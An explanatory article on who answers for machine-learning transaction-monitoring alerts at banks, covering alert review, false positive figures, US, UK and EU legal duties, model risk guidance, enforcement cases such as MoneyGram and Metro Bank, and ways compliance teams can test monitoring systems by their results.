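# How Compliance Staff Can Answer for Machine Learning Alerts They Cannot Fully Evaluate

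## How a suspicious-transaction alert is made and reviewed

Transaction monitoring is the automated checking of customers' payments for signs of money laundering or other financial crime. Most countries legally require banks, payment companies and some other businesses to do it, and to send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a crime. The monitoring software issues an alert when a payment, customer or pattern needs a decision. A compliance employee, the reviewer, then closes the alert or escalates it for deeper investigation.

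The software traditionally used rules that anyone in the compliance department could read. Banks are now adding machine learning programs, which derive their own criteria from past data and give each alert or customer a risk score, a number that ranks how suspicious it is. Some of these programs also close alerts automatically. Reviewers sign decisions based on these scores, but few of them could judge whether the program that produces the scores works. What they can reasonably answer for depends on their role in the process and the information available to them in that role.

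### From a payment to a report

*Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, a 2026 audit of Dutch anti-money-laundering policy by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, contains a fictional case modelled on real bank reports. A small building firm earns €100,000 in half a year from invoices to businesses in related trades. It also receives €50,000 from a single account in five payments with descriptions like "loan part 1", and makes 25 cash withdrawals totalling €50,000.

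Suppose the first of those loan payments arrives at a bank that uses both rules and a scoring model. The payment goes through because banks do this monitoring after the transaction, according to the Dutch Banking Association's industry white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. The payment alone breaks no rule, but the cash withdrawals eventually trigger one that adds up each customer's cash over a period and issues an alert when the total passes a fixed amount. The scoring model then combines the alert with other facts about the firm, including the unusual loan payments, and produces a high score. If the score had been below the bank's cut-off, the software would have closed the alert automatically.

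A team coordinator, who manages the queue and the workload, assigns the alert to a reviewer for a first look, known as triage. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes triage as a quick decision about whether the behaviour has a harmless explanation, needs deeper investigation, or should be reported. The invoices make sense for a building firm but the loan does not, so the reviewer escalates the alert. An investigator with more time then asks the customer for paperwork. In the auditors' version, the customer has none, and the bank files a report because it cannot rule out money laundering.

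The compliance officer, who runs the bank's anti-money-laundering programme, or staff acting for that officer, make the decision to file. According to the Dutch Banking Association, people still take that decision at Dutch banks, whatever produced the alert. In the United States the first SAR is due 30 days after the firm detects the facts behind it, on the timeline in KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on suspicious activity reporting*. The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, a public office that analyses such reports and shares the ones it finds suspicious with law enforcement. (Dutch banks formally report "unusual" transactions until July 2027, when European rules replace the term with "suspicious".)

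Other people influence the case without opening the file. A developer built the scoring model and chose the data behind it, ideally after asking reviewers what they look for. A validator, a specialist independent of the developers, tested whether the model works as intended. Compliance staff check that the model fits the bank's policy, and where software closes alerts, they help check random samples of the closed ones. Experienced reviewers redo some of their colleagues' cases. An internal auditor checks whether everyone followed the bank's procedures.

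A supervisor, the public authority that enforces the rules, examines banks from outside, but its examinations can be limited. The Algemene Rekenkamer reviewed 16 investigations in which the Dutch supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank, had examined customer files. In eight of them, the supervisor had checked compliance with the duty to report, but only by checking whether a report existed, not whether it was complete.

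### Rules, scores and agents

A rule is an instruction, such as the white paper's example, "Generate an alert if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000." A reviewer can read it, compare it with the payment and disagree with it. But a rule usually covers one kind of behaviour with one fixed limit, so this one would flag an honest restaurant after a busy weekend and miss a launderer who deposits €9,900.

A developer trains a scoring model on a table of past alerts, with one alert per row. Most columns hold features, the facts the model uses to make its prediction, such as weekly cash deposits, the stability of the account, or payments to government agencies, which tend to indicate low risk. One column holds the label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether a reviewer escalated the alert, whether the bank filed a SAR, or whether the bank ended the relationship with the customer.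 During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the model's calculations until alerts with a positive label tend to receive higher scores than the rest. The developer then tests the model on alerts held back from training.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 past alerts that resembled the building firm's ended in escalation. A well-calibrated model would give the new alert a score of about 0.3, which is high if only one alert in twenty normally warrants escalation. The bank has to choose a score below which staff will not review an alert.

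This method is supervised learning. An unsupervised model works without labels and flags customers who behave differently from the others. It can detect a type of crime that nobody has labelled yet, but unusual behaviour is mostly innocent, and the Dutch Banking Association warns that such models generally produce more false positives, meaning alerts that turn out to need no report. Banks either use a scoring model to rank the alerts their rules produce and close the lowest-ranked ones, or replace the rules with a model that scores every customer in its scope and issues alerts directly.

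According to the white paper, there is "no gold standard" for labels in transaction monitoring. A supervised model learns from the label column to reproduce what the bank's staff decided in the past. If reviewers cleared a certain kind of invoice fraud throughout 2023, a model trained on their decisions will give that fraud low scores.

An AI agent, by contrast, gathers evidence, recommends a decision and writes up the case. Reviewers and investigators did this work until recently. The agent runs on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. A reviewer can read the whole write-up, but a fluent account may still leave out a crucial payment, and the reviewer has to go back to the evidence to find the omission.

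### How many alerts, and how many are wrong

Official statistics count reports rather than alerts, because an alert that a bank closes never leaves the bank. FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Dutch banks more than doubled their reports, from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to over 530,000 in 2024, according to the English summary of the audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). The banks it examined had the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering, while the Dutch intelligence unit that receives their reports had 64.

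The usual figure for false positives is 90 to 95% of alerts, but it is poorly sourced. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, write only that rates above this level are "frequently reported" for rule-based systems. Sanction Scanner, a software vendor, gives the same range in its blog post *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, then cites an estimate from the research firm Everest Group that 2 to 4% of alerts merit a SAR, which would make the false positive rate 96 to 98%. Perhaps one figure counts an alert as correct once somebody escalates it, and the other only once the bank files a report. Outsiders cannot check, and some of the firms repeating such figures sell products meant to reduce false positives.

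This range does not hold for every task. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminals' money. Under the older rules, 61% of alerts were correct. With the new system, the share rose to over 89%, while alerts increased from 211 a month to 302. That is roughly 270 correct alerts a month, up from about 130, and about 30 false ones, down from about 80. Even a rule-based system can be right more often than wrong if its target is narrow enough.

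Adoption figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), co-branded with the monitoring vendor Hawk, surveyed 125 banks online. A little over 20% had AI in working use for anti-money-laundering monitoring, and 5% used it at scale. But 65% said they used machine learning for it, so a large part of that use must have been in pilots or experiments. Adoption of AI agents was 11% in monitoring and 21% in case investigations.

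The software company SAS and ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, surveyed 850 ACAMS members and found that 18% had implemented AI or machine learning, according to Banking Exchange's *Slow advancement of AI poses risks to fincrime defense*. Wolters Kluwer's *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026) reports that 31.8% of 148 institutions run AI in production, but that figure covers more than transaction monitoring. About a fifth of banks is a reasonable estimate for 2025. The share using agents is probably higher by now.

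At a hypothetical bank, the monitoring system issues 100,000 alerts a year, of which 5,000 deserve escalation. Software closes the 20,000 with the lowest scores, and reviewers decide the other 80,000, or about 320 every working day. These figures are illustrative, but the 5% share that deserves escalation is within the range that people in the industry quote.

The 20,000 auto-closed alerts would contain about 1,000 of the 5,000 deserving ones if the scores were no better than chance, and none if the scores were perfect for this purpose. Even with perfect scores, 75,000 of the 80,000 alerts left for reviewers would be false positives, just under 94%. The bank would save a fifth of the work, but the mix of alerts each reviewer sees would barely change.

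### What a reviewer cannot see

Most reviewers have no technical knowledge of the model. It produces a score without reasons unless the bank adds a tool to explain it, and compliance departments are short of people with the skills to judge whether the training data were sound. In the Chartis Research survey, 60% of banks ranked insufficient in-house expertise as their main business obstacle to using more AI. Training and hiring can reduce this shortage.

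Firms seldom learn what became of the suspicious activity reports (SARs) they file. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot give firms comprehensive feedback. GAO has separately called for a consistent way to track outcomes across federal efforts against illicit finance. In the Netherlands, the Algemene Rekenkamer reports that the financial intelligence unit sees no legal basis for telling a bank why a transaction became suspicious, although banks want to know. It also reports that the unit has one relationship manager for the entire banking sector.

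FinCEN publishes totals. For example, in 88.6% of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, at least one report from a financial institution or other business was on file about the main subject. Because this figure starts from investigations, it doesn't show how many of the 4.8 million SARs led to any action, or what happened to the one a particular reviewer escalated.

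The bank therefore treats its own decisions as the correct answers, although they are biased. Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, told a congressional subcommittee that penalties for omissions give banks strong incentives to over-report. He spoke for a lobby group of large American banks that would like to file fewer reports, so he has a stake in the claim. If he is right, a model trained on past SARs has partly learned which transactions the bank reported for fear of penalties.

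Reviewers do not see the customers whom no rule or score picked out, and they see none of the 20,000 auto-closed alerts unless someone draws a sample. An experiment by Nahimana and Gaba illustrates how much laundering can go unflagged. They tested a scoring model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, with the cut-off set so that about nine alerts in ten would be right. The model flagged 72 transactions, of which 64 were laundering, so anyone reviewing only those alerts would have thought the system was working very well. But about one transaction in a thousand in the dataset is laundering, so the test contained roughly 1,400 laundering transactions, and the model missed more than 95% of them.

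Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of all relevant cases that the system catches. Nahimana and Gaba could calculate both because every laundering transaction in synthetic data is labeled. A bank with real customers can measure precision, at least by its own standard of what deserved investigation, but it can only estimate recall.

Developers and validators understand the model, but they also don't know the true outcomes or what the system missed. Replacing every reviewer with a data scientist would not solve either problem.

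### What accountability consists of

A person is accountable if they have a duty, have the information and authority to meet it, must explain their actions to someone entitled to ask, and face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. The reviewer who handled the building firm's alert meets all these conditions. The reviewer had to decide what to do about the alert, could see the payments, and could escalate the case. An auditor may later ask for the reasons, and the reviewer could lose a bonus or a job over a careless answer.

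The same reviewer, however, has not seen the 20,000 auto-closed alerts and cannot change the cut-off that closed them. A bank may still write "responsible for alert quality" into the job description, but the reviewer has no means of meeting that duty for these alerts. The Dutch Banking Association asks that people in oversight roles have the mandate, competence and training to intervene. For these alerts, that description fits whoever can change the cut-off or order a sample.

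Reviewers who have the means to check a system may still not use them because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. At the imaginary bank, a reviewer sees at least fifteen harmless alerts for every serious one, so agreeing with a low score is nearly always right. It is also quick, and a closed alert looks the same whether or not the reviewer opened the account history.

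## Who is legally responsible for automated monitoring

Anti-money-laundering law puts the duty to monitor customers on the firm. A bank that buys its scoring model, or lets software close a fifth of its alerts, owes the authorities the same reports as a bank where people read every file. Several people share the work inside the firm, and the law regulates how they divide it in only a few ways. It requires firms to name an officer, sometimes requires a signature from senior leadership, and allows the authorities to fine or bar individuals in some circumstances.

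The table shows the usual division, with the evidence each party would need if someone asked.

| Who | What they answer for | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | A monitoring programme that works, whoever built the software | A risk assessment, written procedures, test results, and staff to match the risks |
| The board | Approving the programme and paying for it | What directors knew about weaknesses, and what they did next |
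| The named officer | Running the programme and deciding what to report | Evidence that the system catches what it should, and the warnings the officer passed upward |
| The validator | An independent test of the model | The method, the findings, and what the test could not establish |
| The reviewer | Decisions on the alerts they open | The evidence they saw and their reasons |
| The vendor | Whatever the contract with the bank requires | Test results, known limits, and notice of changes to the model |

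Suppose a vendor's model gives the building firm's loan payments a low score and software closes the alert. The bank may have a claim against the vendor, but the supervisor will pursue the bank. So the contract has to guarantee the bank access to the evidence it will later need about the model.

### The compliance officer in the United States

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires banks and many other financial firms to have internal controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Banks usually call this person the BSA officer. The officer runs the programme, including the monitoring software, whether or not they can explain how it calculates a score.

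FinCEN proposed a new version of these programme rules in April 2026, in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). In its commentary on the rule, FinCEN calls the officer's authority, independence and access to resources "critical". It says the officer should be able to make decisions about the programme, have enough skilled staff and suitable technology, and not be "overburdened with other responsibilities". But the rule itself would require a firm to designate an officer who is responsible for the programme, works in the United States and is accessible to the regulators.

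Existing rules set no standard for whether a programme is effective, as FinCEN (2026) notes in its summary of the proposed changes. To meet the proposed standard, a bank would have to design a sound programme and then carry it out "in all material respects". If the design was sound, federal regulators could take significant action only over significant or systemic failures in carrying out the programme, and they would have to consult FinCEN first.

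FinCEN gives a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions as an example of a failure to carry out a programme. FinCEN also lists ways a bank might learn of such a problem, including independent tests, examiners' comments, management reports and issues that staff raise. A reviewer who reports that a whole class of invoices keeps getting low scores therefore puts the bank on notice, and the bank risks enforcement if it does nothing about the warning.

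FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction. It encourages firms to consider machine learning and promises that responsible experiments will not, on their own, increase a firm's enforcement risk. This protects a bank's decision to use a scoring model, but it does not protect the bank if the model deteriorates and nobody checks it.

None of this is law yet. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026, and firms would have 12 months to comply after a final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The Treasury's July agenda gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal that month, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these rules as proposals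 in late October. The final rule may change little for the officer, because FinCEN describes responsibility for establishing and implementing the programme as a long-standing expectation that the new text would only make explicit.

### New York's annual certification

Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules requires a firm's board or senior officers to sign a statement each year confirming the steps they took to check the firm's compliance, according to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. The rule took effect in January 2017 and covers state-licensed banks, New York branches of foreign banks and money transmitters, among others. A firm can submit either a resolution signed by every director or a finding by a senior officer, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016).

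Signatories certify that they have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the monitoring programme complies, and that it does comply "to the best of their knowledge", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016). The regulated institution must keep the supporting data for five years.

The clause about necessary steps makes it harder for an officer who knew very little to rely on the phrase about knowledge. The standards the officer signs for include testing the system before and after launch and documenting its assumptions and thresholds, so an officer who never asked for test results could hardly claim to have taken every necessary step. An officer can ask whether anyone sampled the auto-closed alerts, and what they found, without understanding the model's mathematics.

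The state's first draft threatened criminal penalties for a false certification, but the final rule left them out.

### The MoneyGram case

In 2014, FinCEN announced a $1 million penalty against Thomas Haider, who was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. It is the best-known American case against a compliance officer, though it did not involve machine learning. According to FinCEN's announcement, Haider oversaw both the fraud department, which collected thousands of complaints from victims, and the anti-money-laundering department.

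In January 2016 a federal court in Minnesota refused Haider's request to dismiss the case. It accepted the government's theory that an officer can be personally liable for failing to prevent the firm's wilful violations, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016). The court read the Act's penalty provision as covering individual officers and employees (according to the consultancy Comsure's *Individuals can be held liable under US Bank Secrecy Act*), and that reading does not limit liability to the most senior staff.

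In a 2017 settlement, Haider agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He admitted that he had failed to terminate outlets with a high risk of fraud, and that he had organised the programme so that some fraud complaints did not reach the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports. The credit union association NAFCU, in *FinCEN settles with former MoneyGram chief compliance officer*, called it FinCEN's first lawsuit against an individual over a compliance role.

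The case settled before any court ruled on whether the facts justified the penalty, and one district court's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other courts. The facts also differ from those of a hidden model error. The complaints were in Haider's own department, and he could have acted on them. An officer whose scoring model has started giving low scores to invoice fraud may have no such complaints, at least until someone draws a sample. Haider's position is closer to that of an officer who receives the sample results and does not act on them.

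### Effective challenge and its limits

Bank regulators have separate guidance on managing models. In April 2026 three federal agencies issued SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped model testing at American banks since 2011, and a 2021 statement on applying SR 11-7 to anti-money-laundering systems.

The central idea that survives from the older guidance is effective challenge, which is critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. Suppose a validator at the imaginary bank samples the 20,000 auto-closed alerts, estimates that 300 deserved escalation, and recommends a lower cut-off so that software closes fewer alerts. If the head of operations can refuse because the reviewers are busy, and nobody more senior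 hears of it, the bank lacks effective challenge because the validator has expertise and independence but not enough standing.

Most reviewers could not provide this challenge themselves. The Federal Reserve still gives model users a role, since their feedback can improve a model's design and they may question results that look wrong. Internal audit checks whether the bank manages its models rigorously, and generally does not repeat the validator's tests. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method behind a model the bank buys, but they still describe validating the model and continuing to monitor its results as sound practice.

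SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A compliance officer can cite it in an argument with the head of operations, but not as a requirement.

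The agencies' model risk guidance covers only some monitoring systems. Its definition of a model includes machine learning scores but not simple rules. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, including the AI agents that investigate alerts, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for public comment on AI models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

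FinCEN and the bank regulators also disagree somewhat about whether model risk guidance suits anti-money-laundering systems. SR 26-2 treats models that help meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others, which would suggest closer scrutiny of monitoring models. In its April proposal, FinCEN said it shared concerns that applying the guidance to these systems may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted". Nobody has settled this, and a bank could reasonably worry that one authority will criticise it for testing too little while another considers the tests wasteful. Testing the results seems safer, because under either view a bank needs to know whether its programme works.

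### "Super intelligence" at the OCC

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter based more on the harm a system's failure might cause than on its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a crude program that permanently closes alerts may deserve more attention than a sophisticated one that suggests wording to a reviewer.

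Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the two kinds of human oversight in the OCC's framework. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A reviewer who must approve an agent's recommendation is in the loop. An officer who watches samples of auto-closed alerts and can suspend the software is on the loop, but an officer who only receives a monthly chart of those alerts is not. Under the framework, the board and senior management may name an executive and an owner for each use of AI, assign responsibilities, and receive information about important uses.

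The OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it anyway to learn what examiners might ask. In September, state regulators' umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

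US federal supervisors have so far issued no binding standard specific to AI agents that investigate alerts at banks. A bank that uses one must still meet its duties under the Bank Secrecy Act and, if it operates in New York, the state's certification requirement. Meeting those duties depends on whether the bank's programme works, so an officer cannot answer a question about missed cases by pointing to the lack of rules on agents.

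### Individual duties in the United Kingdom

British rules identify responsible individuals more directly. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can take action against that manager, but only if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

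One senior manager is the money laundering reporting officer, who oversees the firm's anti-money-laundering controls. Reviewers normally pass their suspicions to this officer or a deputy, who decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. The FCA's rules require the firm to give the officer enough authority, independence, resources and information to do the job. The FCA can enforce this requirement against the firm, whereas in the United States FinCEN put similar wording in its commentary rather than in a rule.

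Reviewers also have a personal legal duty. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is a crime for someone working in a regulated firm to fail to report money laundering that they know about, suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The duty covers only information they received through their work, so a reviewer would not commit this offence by failing to report an auto-closed alert they never saw. But a low score might not excuse a reviewer who opened the building firm's file, saw the unexplained loan and the cash withdrawals, and closed the alert. A reviewer who suspected nothing has a defence if the employer failed to provide the required training.

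In 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, the former reporting officer at Sonali Bank's British arm, £17,900 over weak controls and barred him from similar roles. Like Haider, Smith had been warned of weaknesses, in his case by internal auditors, but he had reassured the board that the controls were working. When the FCA issued fines in 2024 over financial crime controls at Metro Bank and Starling, it fined the banks rather than individuals.

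Reasonable steps are less clearly defined for AI systems. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. The FCA had maintained that its existing rules, including the Senior Managers regime, already cover AI and that it did not plan special rules. Later that month the FCA opened the Mills Review, which looks at how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and how regulators should respond.

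Compliance officers have duties even without special rules, but they have to guess how many samples, tests and questions would satisfy the FCA. Until there is guidance, an officer's most useful protection is probably evidence that they asked for results at the time and acted on bad ones.

### Human intervention in European law

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 allows firms to make decisions through automated processes, including AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data the firm gathered for its customer checks. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention". Customers can obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report.

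A person is required only for decisions to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. Closing an alert is not one of these decisions, so a bank could argue that its software may close the 20,000 lowest-scoring alerts without a reviewer. An opponent could answer that each closure is in effect a decision to continue the relationship on the same terms. The bank's reading is closer to the wording, but it must still report suspicions however it closes its alerts.

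The same regulation requires a member of the management body to take responsibility for compliance and a compliance officer to handle daily operation and reporting. The firm must give them adequate staff and technology. It may outsource much of the work but remains liable for it, and it cannot outsource the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A bank can therefore buy a model, but someone at the bank must approve the criteria it uses, and that approval means little if the vendor will not disclose them.

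The EU's AI Act has stricter oversight provisions, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy also covers systems that are not high-risk.

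Bank transaction monitoring probably isn't high-risk. Annex III has no entry for anti-money-laundering monitoring by banks. It does include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Its law enforcement entries cover systems that authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, which doesn't obviously describe a bank filing reports under its own legal duty. A bank that reused its money laundering score to decide who gets a loan would find it much harder to avoid the high-risk category.

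Article 26, the European provision that best describes what an overseer needs, probably does not apply to the systems discussed here. Banks can still adopt it voluntarily, and the Dutch Banking Association already asks nearly the same of people in oversight roles.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Boards and senior management would be responsible for oversight, and firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI systems and match controls to each system's importance. Such guidelines aren't legally binding in Singapore, but the authority can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing it.

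### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection to such arrangements in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the people behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the equipment's design had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

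Suppose a vendor updates a bank's scoring model in February, and the new version gives low scores to a common type of invoice fraud, so software closes the alerts. In April the bank's compliance officer signs the New York certification, and a year later the police uncover the fraud. The officer did not write the update and could not have found the flaw by reading the code, but did sign the certification. The vendor may owe the bank no more than a refund.

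The usual reply is that the officer accepts responsibility along with the job, its status and its salary, and can refuse to sign. Executives often answer for work they could not do themselves. A finance director, for example, signs accounts that depend on software nobody in the finance department wrote. Requiring a signature also gives the officer a reason to ask difficult questions beforehand. If nobody has to sign, the head of operations may be the only person with strong views on where to set the cut-off for alerts.

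This reply works only if the officer could have learned about the flaw. In the example, the officer would need to know that the vendor changed the model in February and whether anyone tested the new version. The officer would also need a recent estimate of how many auto-closed alerts deserved escalation, based on a random sample that the vendor did not choose. The validator's unresolved findings and any complaints from reviewers belong in the same file. The officer can use all of this information without understanding the code.

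The officer also needs the power to act on what the file contains by lowering the cut-off, rejecting an update or suspending automatic closing. At the imaginary bank, suspending automatic closing would send reviewers another 20,000 alerts a year, increasing their workload by a quarter. To use that power, the officer must also be able to hire staff or accept a backlog. The officer also needs direct access to the board, because the executive who would pay for the extra staff may not want the board to hear about it.

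Refusing to sign also has to be a realistic option. An officer who expects to lose their job for refusing may sign despite their doubts. The Treasury agenda that Debevoise summarised lists a final rule on whistleblower incentives and protection for December 2026, which may help somewhat. But protection from dismissal does not restore a damaged career, and a bank that loses one officer can look for a replacement who asks fewer questions.

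The crumple zone objection is much weaker when an officer has this information and authority. Haider and Smith had both received warnings. An officer who asked for test results, received misleading ones and signed in good faith has a much stronger complaint about being blamed, and the British test of reasonable steps allows for it. New York's phrase about the signatory's knowledge suggests a similar allowance.

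The reply is far weaker when applied to reviewers, who did not choose the model and have no certificate they could refuse to sign. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring the five loan payments in an open file, provided the reviewer had time to read it.

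## Testing a monitoring system by its results

In June 2016 Metro Bank, a British retail bank, switched on an automated monitoring system that never examined many of its customers' payments. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the program that copied data into the system looked for the wrong date and left out the account record. The system could not match the customer's payments to an account, so it rejected them until something in the account record changed. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), more than 60 million transactions worth £51 billion, about 6% of the total, had gone unmonitored by December 2020. The date error accounted for at least 46.7 million of them.

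Some junior staff knew something was wrong. They had the knowledge for effective challenge but lacked the standing. They raised the rejected records with a senior colleague in 2017, and in January 2018 a committee on financial crime agreed to review the problem. The committee then removed the review from its final minutes, partly because there was "no context" for it. Its papers did not mention the subject again until after April 2019, when the bank came across the date error while testing an upgrade to another system.

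Starling, a digital bank, had a fault in its sanctions screening, which compares customers' names with the government's list of people whose assets banks must freeze. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling, from July 2017 to January 2023 the software compared individual customers with only the 39 people on the British list who had UK citizenship or residency, out of 3,088. For the last seven months it produced no alerts about individual customers. The FCA had pointed out in March 2021 that the bank screened only against people with known British links. When Starling screened its 3.5 million customers properly, it got about 48,000 alerts.

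A simple check would have exposed each failure, and neither was a machine learning error. Metro needed to compare the number of records it sent to the monitoring system each day with the number the system accepted. Starling could have entered a test customer with the name of a listed person living abroad, then checked for an alert.

A compliance team can do much of the testing a scoring model needs without knowing how the software works inside. The team should start by checking the data, because no sample of closed alerts can include a payment that never reached the system.

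### Counting what arrives

The comparison that Metro lacked is known in banking as reconciliation. Metro introduced it for transactions on 17 December 2020, when its database began sending a daily count of records along with the data. Staff could then check that the accepted and rejected records added up to the number sent, and the financial crime team received an automatic email when they did not.

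How serious a fault looks depends on what the bank counts. A staff report from April 2018 found that the system lacked only 0.48% of customer records, but it had rejected almost 11% of March's transactions. The second figure was too high because it included internal transfers that needed no monitoring, which the bank didn't remove from the feed until December 2020. Even so, a chart of rejected transactions would have been hard to overlook. Rejections fell from 1.35 million in July 2019, the month of the repair, to 438 in August.

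Someone must also be responsible for the count. Metro put rejected records into folders that staff opened only occasionally, and it could not later establish who had been responsible before 2020 for ensuring the data was complete.

The count should start from the bank's own ledger of payments, because if a new product never joins the data feed, the number of records sent will still match the number received. The staff report at Metro warned that if a record fails to leave the source system, "it may fail silently".

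A monitoring system can receive complete data and still fail to examine some of it. The crypto company Coinbase Europe failed to monitor 30.4 million transactions properly over 12 months, about 31% of its activity while the faults existed, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). The company blamed three coding errors, which left five of its 21 monitoring scenarios screening only some of the transactions, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). A count of the transactions received might have shown no problem, so a useful test would have compared the number each scenario examined with the number it should have examined.

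Daily counts cost little once a bank has built them, while repairs are slow. Coinbase Europe took almost three years to re-check its transactions, which led to 2,708 late reports. Metro's re-check led to 153, and its own coding error initially left out more than 4,000 alerts. Faulty data feeds seem to recur in British enforcement cases, as the law firm Hickman & Rose observes in *Metro Bank*, which also mentions NatWest, HSBC and Santander.

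Counting records will not catch errors in their contents, such as cash deposits coded as transfers. To find these, a reviewer can take twenty transactions from customers' statements, look each one up in the monitoring system, and compare the amount, the date and the other party. Twenty is far too few to catch a rare fault, but a fault that affects every cash deposit would show up in the first one checked.

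### Known and planted cases

Once the data arrives, the team can check whether the system catches cases that somebody already considers suspicious. Teams usually run past suspicious activity reports through a new model and count how many it flags. The Dutch Banking Association calls the result partial recall. All those cases came from the old controls, so the test includes nothing those controls missed.

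The past cases must also be new to the model. If the developer used the building firm's January payments for training and its February payments for the test, the model may only have learned to recognise that firm. The Dutch Banking Association recommends keeping all of a customer's records in either the training data or the test data.

Planted cases avoid some of these problems. A reviewer invents a customer, and technical staff feed the customer's payments through a copy of the system. The fictional building firm would be a suitable customer. If the system flags the firm, the reviewer can keep altering the case, for example by splitting the loan into ten payments instead of five or spreading the cash withdrawals over a year, until the alert disappears. The reviewer then knows roughly where the system stops flagging this kind of behaviour, and can consider whether a real launderer would find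 that limit.

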